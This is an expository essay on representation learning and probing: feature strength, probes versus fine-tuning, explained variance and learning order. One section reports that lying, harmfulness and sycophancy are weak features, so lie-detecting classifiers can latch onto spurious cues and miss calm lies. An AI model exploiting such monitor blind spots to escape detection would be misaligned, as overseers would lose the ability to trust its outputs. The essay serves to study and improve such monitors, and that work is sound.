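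When models had no evidence to separate the two features, they earned more reward on prompts containing only one of them if the target feature was relatively easy to extract. This supports the part of the account about extractability. When the target was harder to extract, models needed more evidence before they did well on prompts containing only the spurious feature. They needed none for the easiest target, while for others, 1, 5 and 50 per cent of the training prompts had to contain the spurious feature alone.

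The last figure probably overstates what the model learned. The target in that task depended on the number of spaces in the prompt, which was hard to extract. With strong evidence against the spurious feature, reward fell sharply on prompts containing both features, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text every time. If half the prompts contain only the spurious feature and a quarter contain neither, negative text is correct for 75 per cent of all prompts, so a model can stop following the spurious feature without having learned the target.

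Training never included prompts containing only the target. On these prompts, more evidence helped in the rating task, but in most of the other tasks it didn't lead the model to use the target by itself. Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, and they tested one pair of features at a time. I think their experiment is good evidence that extractability matters under reinforcement learning, but much weaker evidence that adding counterexamples fixes the problem.

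### Giving each feature a strength

These experiments compare particular pairs of features. A 2026 study of "feature strength" tests whether a single number per feature can predict which of any two a model will prefer. The author designed the experiments and wrote them up, but an AI system did most of the work. The author didn't review the code in detail, thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and gives the overall story about an 80 per cent chance of being correct. The biggest worry is the quality of the generated passages, which the author only spot-checked.

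The study covers 37 features with two values each, including Spanish or English, code or prose, confident or hedged, truthful or lying, and whether the text contains a certain emoji. Of the 666 possible pairs of features, 663 allow passages with all four combinations of values. Each of these pairs gives two contests, because the training data can link the values in two ways, for a total of 1,326. One language model wrote most of the passages, and another checked that they had the intended features.

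In one contest, the training passages are Spanish code, labelled X, and English prose, labelled Y. The test passages are Spanish prose and English code. The main model is Qwen3-1.7B, and the author trained three classifiers for comparison:

- a fully fine-tuned model, in which training could change every weight
- a linear probe on the original model's activations, averaged over the whole passage
- a linear probe on the original model's activations at the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to answer

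The measure of preference uses log-odds. If a classifier gives X a probability *p*, the log-odds of X are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Zero means that X and Y are equally likely, and each additional unit, called a nat, multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For each test passage, the author takes the log-odds of the answer that feature A indicates over the answer that feature B indicates:

margin of A over B = average of these log-odds over the two kinds of test passage

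To compare emotional tone with lying, for example, suppose the training passages are emotional lies, labelled X, and unemotional truths, labelled Y. An emotional but accurate passage about the human skeleton should then get X if the classifier follows tone and Y if it follows lying. In the study, the log-odds for this passage were 10.4 in favour of tone, or about 33,000 to 1. Another passage attributed the tides to underground clockwork, in unemotional sentences that were all false. It should get Y if the classifier follows tone and X if it follows lying. The log-odds were 5.6 in favour of tone, or about 270 to 1. If these two passages were typical, the average margin would be (10.4 + 5.6) / 2 = 8.0 nats in favour of tone.

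The author then looked for a strength for each feature such that

margin of A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. If tone is 8 nats stronger than lying and a third feature is 3 nats stronger than lying, tone should beat the third feature by about 5 nats. Adding 100 to every strength wouldn't change these predictions, because they depend only on differences.

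To test the rule, the author left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the rest and predicted the missing result. The prediction was correct for 92.4 per cent of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5 per cent with probes. Passage length, topic and layout predicted winners about as well as a coin toss, so they are unlikely to explain the preferences. On a sample of 100 pairs, the ranking of features was also similar in other models, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.92 for fine-tuning and at least 0.98 for probes.

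Feature strengths don't fully explain a model's preferences, which can also depend on how the training data pairs the features. A model fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones followed mood, but one fine-tuned to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones followed confidence. This kind of reversal was rare with probes, and the author couldn't find its cause. When two features were about equally strong, around 40 per cent of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every passage. A margin near zero is therefore as ambiguous as a preference score near zero was for images.

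### Lying is a weak feature

The strongest features included the language of a passage and leetspeak, in which digits replace some letters throughout. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. Fine-tuning a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, made all of these safety-related features stronger, especially harmfulness, but most of them remained weak.

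This is a problem for anyone training a classifier to detect lies. If the lies in its training data also tend to be more emotional, the classifier may learn to detect emotion. It would then look accurate on similar data but miss calm lies. Making the lies more blatant helped only a little. On average across features, intensifying the weaker feature moved a fine-tuned model towards it by 3.7 nats and a probe by 0.22 nats. When one feature clearly won, the margin was often 5 to 20 nats.

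Breaking the correlation in the training data worked better. The author added one of the two missing combinations, such as calm lies, with labels that followed the weaker feature, and tested the classifier on the other. This usually moved the classifier 10 to 20 nats towards the weaker feature, and in 69 per cent of cases the classifier then got the remaining combination right. The method consistently failed when the original gap was above about 12.7 nats, and most of those failures involved safety-related features such as lying.

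### Why probes and fine-tuned models choose differently

For a probe on averaged activations, a feature's strength closely follows how far it moves those activations. A short calculation shows why. Let *d*_A be the difference between the average activations for the two values of feature A, and *d*_B the same for feature B. Suppose the features' effects simply add together, so a passage's activations are

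*m* ± *d*_A/2 ± *d*_B/2

where *m* is the overall average. In training, the two signs always match, so the averages of the two classes differ by *d*_A + *d*_B. A simple probe measures how far a new passage lies along that direction from *m*. For a test passage in which A indicates X and B indicates Y, the result is

(*d*_A + *d*_B) · (*d*_A − *d*_B)/2 = (‖*d*_A‖² − ‖*d*_B‖²)/2

The terms that involve both features cancel, so the score is half the squared length of A's difference minus half the squared length of B's. If the lengths are 3 and 2, the score is (9 − 4)/2 = 2.5 in favour of A. This formula is exact for a probe that assigns each passage to the nearer class average, and approximate for the probes in the study. The same squares appeared in the earlier linear model of amplified features.

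If a feature's two values are equally common, ‖*d*_A‖²/4 is also the variance that the feature explains in this simplified model. A probe trained on ambiguous data therefore tends to rely on whichever feature explains more of the variance in its input activations. The probe is trained on a frozen representation, but fine-tuning can change the layers that produce the representation, so it may favor a different feature.

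Across the 37 features, the rankings from fine-tuning and from the passage-averaged probe correlated at 0.63. The author calls this weak, though it is moderate by ordinary standards. The probe and the fine-tuned model still chose differently in many pairs. Much of the disagreement involved safety-related features and small inserted marks, such as a random string of characters. The marks were much stronger in fine-tuning than their effect on the average activations would suggest. The author suspects that a fine-tuned model can learn to attend to a cue in one place, whereas averaging over the passage dilutes it.

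A probe's results depend heavily on the position it reads from, and also on the layer. The size of a feature's activation difference at the position where the model is about to answer had a correlation of 0.85 with the feature's fine-tuning strength. The language of a passage was a strong feature in early and late layers but much weaker in the middle ones. The pattern was reversed for whether a passage argued for a position. So a probe's preference on averaged activations is a poor guide to what the fine-tuned model will prefer, and a probe at the answer position is a better one.

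The feature-strength study and the study by Lovering and colleagues both involve probes and fine-tuning, but their results don't conflict because they measure different things. Lovering and colleagues measured extractability by training the whole network to detect each feature separately, so their measure includes the changes fine-tuning can make to a representation. The feature-strength study measures which feature a probe uses when only the probe's weights can change.

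Decodability after fine-tuning is even less reliable as a sign of preference. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) studied BERT models trained to rely less on a known shortcut. One shortcut was to assume that a sentence implies another if it contains all of the other's words. They used linear probes to detect this overlap and measured extractability by compression. Compression is the length of a code without a probe divided by its length with one, so higher compression means the overlap is easier to extract.

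On test pairs where the overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, an ordinary fine-tuned model was right 38.9 per cent of the time, and a model trained with one debiasing method was right 75.3 per cent of the time. The debiased model relied less on the shortcut in its answers, but the shortcut was easier to read from its representation, with a compression of 4.8 compared with 3.2 for the ordinary model. Mendelson and Belinkov found the same pattern with several debiasing methods. Anyone judging the debiasing by probing alone would have concluded that it made the model worse.

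### Naming the feature in the prompt

Researchers can also use instructions to influence a language model's preference without changing the examples. In the feature-strength study, the author added a description of one feature to the prompt and told the model to classify by that feature alone. Compared with a neutral prompt, this moved the fine-tuned model towards the named feature in a large majority of cases, including most of those where it had favoured a competing feature. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the instruction worked even for lying. Preference for a few of the strongest features weakened when they were named, perhaps because it had little room to increase.

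Naming a feature in the instruction changed which answer the fine-tuned model learned to give, but it hardly changed the results of probes on activations averaged over the passage. The instruction came before the passage, so it could have affected those activations, but they barely changed. Even with better instructions, a monitor built from such a probe still needs training data that separates the features.

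Instructions can also keep a model from learning a feature. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on replies that were always in Spanish and always in capital letters. When they included an instruction such as "You always speak in Spanish" in the training prompts and removed it for testing, the model replied in English but still used capitals. The instruction makes Spanish replies likely from the start, so training has less error to correct and changes the model's general behaviour less. The shortcut in LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis held back the learning of XOR in much the same way.

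The feature-strength study names the feature the model should use to classify, while Tan and colleagues name a trait they don't want the model to show once the instruction is removed. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, includes a rough mathematical model of Tan and colleagues' technique. It predicts that an instruction will work better the more strongly it brings out the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning. Researchers can measure this on the original model, so they can compare instructions without training a new model for each one.

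## How much of a representation does a feature explain?

When a probe on a frozen language model could use either of two features, it tended to use the one that changed the activations more. A decoding score doesn't show the size of that change, because a probe can magnify a small difference by giving it a large weight. Explained variance measures the size with a regression that predicts the activations from the feature, rather than the feature from the activations.

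### Predicting the activations

Let *h* be the list of activations for one input, *h̄* the average of these lists over all inputs, and *ĥ* the regression's prediction of *h* from the feature. The explained variance is

*R*² = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

The denominator is the representation's total variance, and the numerator is the variance that remains once we know the feature. If a feature has only a few values, as colour does, the regression's best prediction is the average representation of all the pictures with that colour. *R*² is then the share of the variance due to differences between the colour averages rather than differences among pictures of the same colour. Researchers calculate it on held-out inputs, because adding even a meaningless feature can improve the fit to the inputs used for the regression.

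A feature with a small share of the variance can be easy to decode even with some noise, which the earlier layer with a colour unit and a shape unit did not have. Suppose *a* and *b* are independent features, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. A layer with two units represents them as (3*a*, 0.3*b*), plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each unit.

| Source of variance | Variance | Share of total (%) |
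|---|---|---|
| Feature *a* | 3² = 9 | 98.96 |
| Feature *b* | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Noise in both units | 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 | 0.05 |

A probe can read *b* from the sign of the second unit. It makes a mistake only if the noise pushes that unit six standard deviations the wrong way, which happens about once in a billion inputs. Mistakes about *a* are rarer still. A probe can therefore decode both features almost perfectly, even though *a* explains about 99 per cent of the variance and *b* about 1 per cent.

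These shares depend on the scale of the units. If we multiplied the second unit's activation by ten and divided its outgoing weights by ten, the network would produce the same outputs, but *b* would now explain about 49 per cent of the variance. Some researchers repeat the calculation after giving every unit the same variance, to check that a few high-variance units haven't determined the result.

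### A distinction from neuroscience

Neuroscientists used both kinds of regression before machine learning researchers did. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records activity in small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels, while a person looks at pictures or listens to speech. An encoding model uses the stimuli to predict the activity, and a decoding model uses the activity to predict information about the stimuli. *Encoding and decoding in fMRI* (Naselaris, Kay and colleagues, 2011) describes the two as complementary.

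Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the distinction to artificial networks, where most probes are decoders. They recommend encoders for comparing sets of features, because two sets may be equally decodable even though one accounts for more of the activity. If phonetic features predict a layer's activations better than syntactic features, the layer is closer to a phonetic processor than a syntactic one.

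This comparison is fair only if the two feature sets are similarly rich. Ivanova and colleagues give an extreme example, a feature set that lists every letter of every word in a sentence. That set would almost certainly predict the activations better than a set of grammatical labels, but we would learn very little about the network from it.

Neuroscientists also use regression to compare networks with brains. They usually test how well a network's units predict recordings from neurons. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) added the opposite test. It used responses in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region involved in recognising objects, to predict the activations of units in vision networks. Networks that explained about 50 per cent of the variance in the neurons' responses often contained units that the neurons could not predict. Predictions from one monkey to another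 worked equally well in both directions. In *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), the same researchers report that the units the neurons predicted best also predicted how accurately humans and macaques tell objects apart better than the other units did.

A network can score low in the reverse direction simply because its activations vary in more ways than the recordings can predict. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with an added penalty that concentrated its variance in fewer directions. The share of its variance that macaque recordings explained rose from 12 to 29 per cent, though the network predicted the neurons somewhat less well. The recordings came from 168 sites, so a linear regression on them can reproduce at most 168 independent directions of variation. The score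 may therefore have risen partly because the network had fewer directions to predict, whether or not it became more like a brain.

### Who is speaking, and what sound are they making?

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) compared decoding with encoding in wav2vec2, a 12-layer speech model pretrained on 960 hours of audiobook recordings. They first trained linear probes to identify the speaker and the phone (the individual speech sound) in a short slice of audio. At the best layer for each feature, the probes identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the phone with 70.3 per cent. Both figures are averages in which each speaker or phone counts equally, however often it occurs.

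We can't conclude from the scores that the model represents speakers more strongly than phones, because the two tasks have different numbers of labels, baselines and levels of difficulty. Adjusting for chance wouldn't be enough, because neither score measures how much of the layer's variation the labels produce.

For the encoding probe, Shen and colleagues used ridge regression to predict the model's activations from several blocks of features at once. The blocks described the acoustics of the sound (25 measurements, such as pitch and loudness), the probability of each phone, the speaker, the grammar of the sentence and the word. They then removed one block, fitted the regression again and measured how much worse it did:

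contribution of a block = *R*² with all blocks − *R*² without that block

All the contributions are shares of the same total variance, so they can be compared directly. At every layer of the base model, removing the acoustic measurements reduced the explained variance more than removing the speaker did, even at the last layer, where the speaker was easiest to decode. Phones also contributed more than the speaker, although the decoding scores suggest the opposite order.

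The contrast was sharpest in a version of wav2vec2 that the researchers had fine-tuned to identify speakers. In its top four layers, the regression explained most of the variance with the full set of features and almost none without the speaker block. Removing the phone block made hardly any difference. Yet a linear probe could identify phones from those layers with better accuracy than always guessing the most common phone. Like *b* in the two-unit layer, phones had a small effect on the activations, which a probe could detect.

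That result may be partly specific to familiar voices, because Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same recordings that they used for the probes. Another speaker-identification model, tuned on different recordings, gave results much like the base model's on this test. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a feature's decodability can differ from the share of variance it explains, but weaker evidence about what speaker-identification models usually represent.

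The size of a block also affects its measured contribution, as Ivanova and colleagues had warned. The word block had 100 numbers for each word. When Shen and colleagues compressed it to 25 numbers, its contribution to the base model fell to 57 per cent of the original, and with ten numbers it fell to 29 per cent. They therefore trust comparisons of one feature across models more than rankings of features within a model. Shuffling a block, which keeps the number of inputs the same, gave nearly the same results as removing it, so the removal didn't distort the measurements.

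### When two features overlap

Removing a block measures only the variance it explains beyond what the other blocks explain. Suppose *a* and *b* are again 1 or −1 but now agree on 90 per cent of inputs, so their correlation is 0.8, and a layer consists of a single unit with activation *a* + *b*. Either feature alone explains 90 per cent of the variance and the two together explain all of it, so removing either one lowers the explained variance by only 10 percentage points.

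| Measure | *a* (%) | *b* (%) | Sum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the feature alone | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Variance lost when the feature is removed | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Neither row divides the variance correctly between the features, since they share 80 per cent of it. If *a* and *b* always agreed, removing either one alone would leave the explained variance unchanged, while removing both would eliminate it. Researchers can detect the overlap by removing the two features together, as Shen and colleagues did, but no regression can determine which feature the shared part belongs to.

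Shen and colleagues used the same method to ask whether language models represent grammar or only words that tend to have particular grammatical roles. In BERT, removing either block made the predictions worse, though removing the word block did more damage. They conclude that grammar makes an independent contribution. But the word block only approximated the word's identity. A linear probe recovered the part of speech from it only 62.8 per cent of the time, so the grammar block may have supplied some information about words that the word block's 100 numbers had left out.

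### Why wide layers are easy to decode

In the speaker-tuned model, the phones had some connection to the sounds the network had learned to process. But Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can succeed even on a layer that has learned nothing, if the layer is wide enough.

Imagine a layer with *d* units, each of which computes a function *ψ* of the input chosen at random. A large class of smooth features can be written as a weighted average over all the functions that might have been chosen:

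*z*(*x*) = average over *ψ* of *β*(*ψ*)*ψ*(*x*)

where *β* gives the weight on each function. The layer contains a random sample of these functions. If a probe gives each unit its weight *β* divided by *d*, it computes the average over the sample, which approaches the true average as the sample grows, just as the result of a larger opinion poll tends to be closer to the opinion of the whole population.

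Suppose no unit's output is ever larger than *K*, and the weights each feature needs have a root-mean-square size of at most *R*. For *k* features, the expected squared error is then at most *kK*²*R*²/*d*. It follows that suitable probe weights exist, with an error of at most *ε* and a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, whenever

*d* ≥ *kK*²*R*² / (*εδ*)

For two features, 1,600 random units are enough when *K* = 1, *R* = 2, *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05. A feature that depends on the input in a more complicated way has a larger *R*, and the number of units needed rises with the square of *R*. The argument shows that good weights exist, but training a probe still means finding them from a limited number of examples.

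Researchers restrict probes to weighted sums to stop them from recovering everything that an untrained network preserves. But if the network has enough random units, this restriction doesn't rule out any feature in the class.

The argument doesn't extend to explained variance. Suppose a layer contains *k* features, each with a variance of 1, and *M* further directions of variation that have nothing to do with them, each with a variance of *s*². A linear probe recovers the features perfectly, but the share of variance they explain is

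*R*² = *k* / (*k* + *s*²*M*)

If a representation has two features and 198 other directions of equal variance, the features explain 2/200, or 1 per cent, of its variance. Kutluozen and colleagues call this share the reverse *R*², and they call decoding the features from the representation the forward direction. They use "linear world model" for a representation in which a chosen set of features accounts for most of the variance, which is a much stronger condition than the features being decodable.

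### How much could the features explain at most?

A reverse *R*² of 0.2 is hard to judge without knowing what was possible. One number that enters a linear regression can move the predicted activations along only one direction, and *r* numbers can move them along at most *r*. The directions that contain the most variance are the principal components. The first is the direction in which the cloud of representations is most spread out, the second is the most spread-out direction at right angles to it, and so on. If *λᵢ* is the variance along the *i*th component, no set of *r* independent features can have a reverse *R*² above

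ceiling = (*λ*₁ + … + *λᵣ*) / (sum of all *λᵢ*)

If the first component contains 25 per cent of the variance, a single feature can explain at most 25 per cent, so one that explains 20 per cent achieves four-fifths of the maximum. In the layer (3*a*, 0.3*b*), the maximum for one feature is about 99 per cent. Feature *a* achieves nearly all of that maximum, and *b* achieves 1 per cent of it.

Kutluozen and colleagues add a measure they call spectral concentration. They rescale each of the *r* leading components to a variance of 1 and calculate the reverse *R*² of the result. This gives the average share of a leading component's variance that a linear function of the features explains, and it weights the components equally, whatever their original variance. For *b* alone it is zero, because the leading component depends only on *a*.

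The researchers tested these measures on small networks for which they knew the correct answer. Each input came from a point in a square, so its two underlying features were the point's coordinates. They passed the coordinates through 256 fixed random cosine functions and gave the results to a network with ReLU units. They trained some networks, together with a linear readout, to output the coordinates. For some of these, they also used weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training.

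| Network with 1,024 units | Forward *R*² | Reverse *R*² | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Untrained | About 1 | About 0.2 | 0.25 |

A linear probe can't distinguish these networks, since even an untrained one with about 100 units allowed almost perfect decoding of the coordinates. The reverse *R*² separates all three, and shows that two networks that learned the same task equally well can use different shares of their activations for it. Kutluozen and colleagues had predicted the effect of weight decay, reasoning that if the coordinates produced only small differences in the activations, the readout would need large weights, which weight decay penalises. But they applied weight decay to every weight in the network, so the experiment doesn't show that the readout alone was responsible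 for the effect.

The untrained network's reverse *R*² is low mainly because its variance is spread over hundreds of components, and the first two hold only 25 per cent of it. That 25 per cent is the ceiling for any two features, and the coordinates reach roughly four-fifths of it. The spectral concentration is 0.71. So the coordinates lie mostly in the random network's major directions, alongside many other directions, most of which are curved functions of the same two coordinates.

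Such curvature can matter when a probe is used on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers fitted probes to points near the centre of the square and tested them on points further out. The probes stayed almost perfect on both trained networks, but their *R*² fell to 0.89 on the untrained one.

### Positions in a pretrained vision network

DINOv3-B/16 is a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. To find out how it represents positions, Kutluozen and colleagues generated cartoon scenes, each with four people and two animals. They controlled each figure's horizontal position and depth exactly, which gives 12 features per scene. They generated 10,000 scenes in an underwater style and 10,000 in a Wild West style, and recorded the 768 activations that the network uses to summarise each image.

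| Measure | Pretrained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Forward *R*² | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse *R*² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of ceiling reached (underwater scenes) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |

Linear probes recover the positions well from the pretrained network, but the positions explain only 18 per cent of the variance, about a third of what 12 features could explain. Results were similar for photographs of faces, where 40 attributes such as smiling explained 17 per cent of the variance, or 28 per cent of what 40 features could explain.

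The first row exaggerates the effect of training. The untrained network's activations are much smaller, so the ridge penalty constrained its probe more. With a penalty chosen separately for each network, the untrained network's forward *R*² rose from 0.33 to 0.66, compared with 0.91 for the pretrained network. Most of the remaining difference at this width came from the animals, which are small and which random units capture poorly.

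A comparison in the paper's appendix makes the reverse *R*² look less impressive. The researchers shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels and ran the same regressions on the raw pixels. Positions could be decoded with an *R*² of 0.995, and they explained 17 per cent of the variance in the pixels, or 42 per cent of the ceiling. By these measures, position is far more prominent in the pretrained network's representation than in that of an untrained network of the same design, but no more prominent than in the pixels.

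If the network represents position in the same way in both drawing styles, a probe trained on underwater scenes should also work on Wild West scenes. When the probe used activations averaged over the parts of each image, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. For the untrained network, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. Kutluozen and colleagues emphasise that pretraining's advantage was about 0.4 in both cases, and they take this as evidence that pretraining's contribution doesn't depend on style.

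A constant gap does not show that much, because the pretrained network's own score also dropped considerably. Correlation ignores errors of scale, and the scale of the activations differed so much between styles that the plain *R*² was meaningless. After the researchers rescaled the predictions using half of the new scenes, *R*² on the network's summary activations was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for the untrained network. Some of what the probe had learned about position carried over, but most of its accuracy was specific to the style.

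### The share depends on how we describe the feature

Position may also account for some of the other 82 per cent of DINOv3's summary activations, in ways that a linear regression can't capture. Another part reflects properties that the researchers left out of the regression, such as the direction each person faces.

An angle shows how large this second part can be. Suppose two units represent the angle *θ* of an object as (cos *θ*, sin *θ*), so that the representation moves round a circle as the object turns. The angle determines both activations completely. But if we give the regression the angle as a single number from −π to π, the regression explains only 3/π², or about 30 per cent, of the variance. If we give it the sine and cosine instead, it explains all of the variance, even though only our description of the feature has changed.

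The choice of features and how they are coded can reverse a comparison between networks. Kutluozen and colleagues compared DINOv3-B/16 with its untrained version on a standard set of pictures of simple three-dimensional objects. When they coded cyclic properties by their sines and cosines and left categories out, the trained network's reverse *R*² was 0.56 lower. When they coded every property as a single number, it was 0.08 higher. They conclude that such a comparison is defined only for a stated set of features and a stated way of coding them.

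The untrained network's high score under the first description also shows that a feature can explain a lot of variance without any learning. In pictures of one object on a plain background, a few simple properties determine most of the pixels. They explained 84 per cent of the variance of the raw pixels in this dataset, so they will also explain much of the variance in a random network whose representation stays close to its input.

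Even when a set of features explains nearly all of a layer's activity, a different set may explain it equally well. In the layer (3*a*, 0.3*b*), we could replace the independent features *a* and *b* with *c* = (*a* + *b*)/2 and *d* = (*a* − *b*)/2. These are also uncorrelated, and together they explain exactly as much as *a* and *b* do, but each explains about 50 per cent, whereas *a* explained 99 per cent and *b* explained 1. A good fit is therefore evidence that the layer represents the space the features span, but not that the network divides that space into those same features. Assuming that it does is the "feature fallacy" that Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) discuss in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*.

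Rare features have small shares of the variance because they seldom appear in the inputs, which has little to do with the network. If a feature is present in a fraction *p* of the inputs and shifts the activations by a distance *s* each time, it contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)*s*². A feature present in 1 per cent of the inputs contributes about 1/25 as much variance as one that is present in half of them and shifts the activations just as far. A word that appears in one text in a hundred might change a model's answer every time it appears and still account for almost none of the variance.

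## Why do equally well-learned features take up unequal shares of a representation?

A feature may explain little of a layer's variance because it is rare, because the network has learned it badly, or because the task doesn't require it. Lampinen and colleagues designed their 2024 experiments to rule out the last two reasons. They trained networks to report several independent features of each input through separate outputs, generally until accuracy on held-out inputs was above 95 per cent for every feature. The features then mattered equally to the task, but the amounts of variance they explained could still differ by a factor of ten.

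### An easy feature and a hard one

In the main experiment, the inputs were lists of 32 bits (64, according to the paper's appendix). The easy feature was the value of a single bit, *A*. The hard feature was the parity of four other bits:

easy = *A*

hard = (*W* + *X* + *Y* + *Z*) mod 2

The remaining bits were random, and each feature was 0 as often as it was 1. The network had four hidden layers and was trained on 4,096 examples. Lampinen and colleagues measured explained variance in the last hidden layer, which had 64 units. Each output is a weighted sum of the same 64 activations, so the network must have made both features linearly readable by that layer.

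The trained networks computed both features perfectly on held-out inputs. But the easy feature explained more than 50 per cent of the variance in their representations and the hard one only about 5 per cent, according to a 2025 summary by Lampinen and colleagues. A tenfold difference in variance is about a threefold difference in distance (√10 ≈ 3.2), so output weights about three times as large for the hard feature can make up for it, and the difference would not show in the network's answers.

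The gap widened during training. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but the variance due to that feature kept growing long afterwards, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was rising fastest. The researchers divided by the total variance at the end of training, so the growth was in absolute size, not just share. In a network they examined unit by unit, the units that came to vary most with the hard feature had started out varying most with the easy one, and their response to the easy one grew too. Training may have amplified these units to represent the hard feature and amplified the easy feature along with it, though the measurements don't establish that.

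### Learning order and intermediate steps

Parity is harder to learn than copying a bit, requiring a larger network, more examples and more training steps. The easy feature also has an advantage before training starts, since a linear probe could decode it from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy. To find out how much of the gap was due to learning order, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on one feature until they had mastered it, then added the other.

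Training on the easy feature first made little difference, because networks learn it first anyway. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The hard feature explained more variance at first, but soon after training on the easy feature began, the easy feature explained more.

Much of the remaining gap comes from the steps a network needs to compute a hard feature. For example, one network might compute XOR, the parity of two bits, by subtracting "both bits are 1" from "at least one bit is 1", as in the earlier example. Another might detect "only the left bit is 1" and "only the right bit is 1" and add the results.

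| Bits | XOR | At least one | Both | Only left | Only right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If all four pairs of bits are equally common, every unit in the table has a variance of 3/16, and XOR explains 1/16 of it.

 Since 1/16 is a third of 3/16, XOR explains only a third of the variance in either network, even though each network's output can compute XOR exactly. The other two-thirds comes from differences between pairs of bits that have the same XOR. By contrast, a single bit explains all the variance of a unit that copies it.

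The two networks also discard different information. The one that uses "at least one" and "both" represents (1, 0) and (0, 1) identically, while the other represents (0, 0) and (1, 1) identically. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, no transformation can fully convert one representation into the other. By contrast, all the natural ways of representing a linear feature are equivalent up to a linear transformation.

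To include these intermediate steps, the researchers predicted the activations using a separate input for each of the 16 possible patterns of the four relevant bits, so the regression could capture any function of those bits. The easy feature still explained much more variance than the hard one when a network had learned both together. When the network had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and for some hard features it slightly reversed. Learning order and intermediate steps together seem to account for most of the gap.

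However, the regression on patterns may overstate the hard feature's share of the variance. In an untrained network, the 16 patterns already explained more variance than the easy feature did, so some of the variance they explain after training may be left over from the input and unrelated to computing the hard feature.

The same trend appeared when networks learned four features at a time, drawn from five levels of difficulty. Adding linear features reduced the variance that the other features explained, and adding hard ones increased the variance that simpler features explained. This evidence is weaker than that from the two-feature experiment, because networks learned the hardest feature reliably only when the other three were linear.

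### Rare features, late answers and many possible values

A feature's share of a representation depends on how common the feature is in the training data, as well as how difficult it is. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features. One of each kind appeared in 50 per cent of examples and the other in 10 per cent. The rarer feature of each kind explained less of the representation's variance, although the networks output all four perfectly. The researchers suggest that networks learn common features earlier because those features receive more updates during training.

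Part of this effect is arithmetic, because a rare feature adds less variance than a common one even when both move the activations equally far. Here, the rare feature would explain only 36 per cent as much. A smaller share therefore doesn't by itself show that training gave the rare feature a weaker representation.

In transformers, the order in which the model reported features also affected how much variance they explained. Each transformer had an encoder that read a string of 40 letters and a decoder that reported eight features of the string one after another. The features ranged from whether certain letters matched a target exactly to whether the number of matches was odd. Across 128 datasets with the features in random order, those reported earlier generally explained more variance in the decoder's last layer. Simpler features also explained more there, but this comparison differs from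 the one in the simple networks. The transformer features didn't share a single list of activations, because the decoder reported each one at a different step.

Another experiment used English sentences generated from a small grammar. Near the output, the identity of a noun explained far more variance than whether it was singular or plural, and whether the sentence was positive, neutral or negative explained more than whether it was in the present or past tense. In each pair, the feature with the larger share has more possible values. This makes sense because a network has to keep all the values apart, and *K* values can spread along as many as *K* − 1 directions, which is only one direction for a feature with two values.

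### When the easy feature doesn't dominate

Deeper networks had somewhat larger gaps between easy and hard features, as did networks with smaller initial weights. Width made little difference. Neither did the choice of optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), unless the researchers used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

With dropout, the easy feature still dominated in networks trained with stochastic gradient descent or AdaGrad. With Adam, the hard feature explained slightly more variance at moderate dropout rates, and the gap also disappeared or reversed with most of the other optimisers tested. These changes appeared only at the very end of training. When accuracy on the hard feature was between 90 and 95 per cent, the easy feature still dominated with every optimiser.

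The transformers trained on letter strings did not show this reversal, even after reaching more than 99 per cent accuracy. Other tasks did produce exceptions to the preference for simple features. In transformers trained on strings of nested brackets, the type of the first bracket explained the most variance near the output, as its simplicity would suggest, but nesting depth explained the most at the end of the encoder. In some image networks, shape took up the largest share even though it was the feature they learned most slowly. The preference for simple features is common in these experiments, but it isn't reliable enough for a researcher to correct for it in a new network without measuring it.

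### What a simplified picture leaves out

Researchers often study a layer by keeping only its leading principal components. Lampinen and colleagues tried this on one of their networks. Accuracy on the easy feature was perfect with two components, but accuracy on the hard feature was no better than chance until they kept at least four. When they removed the leading components instead, accuracy on the easy feature fell first.

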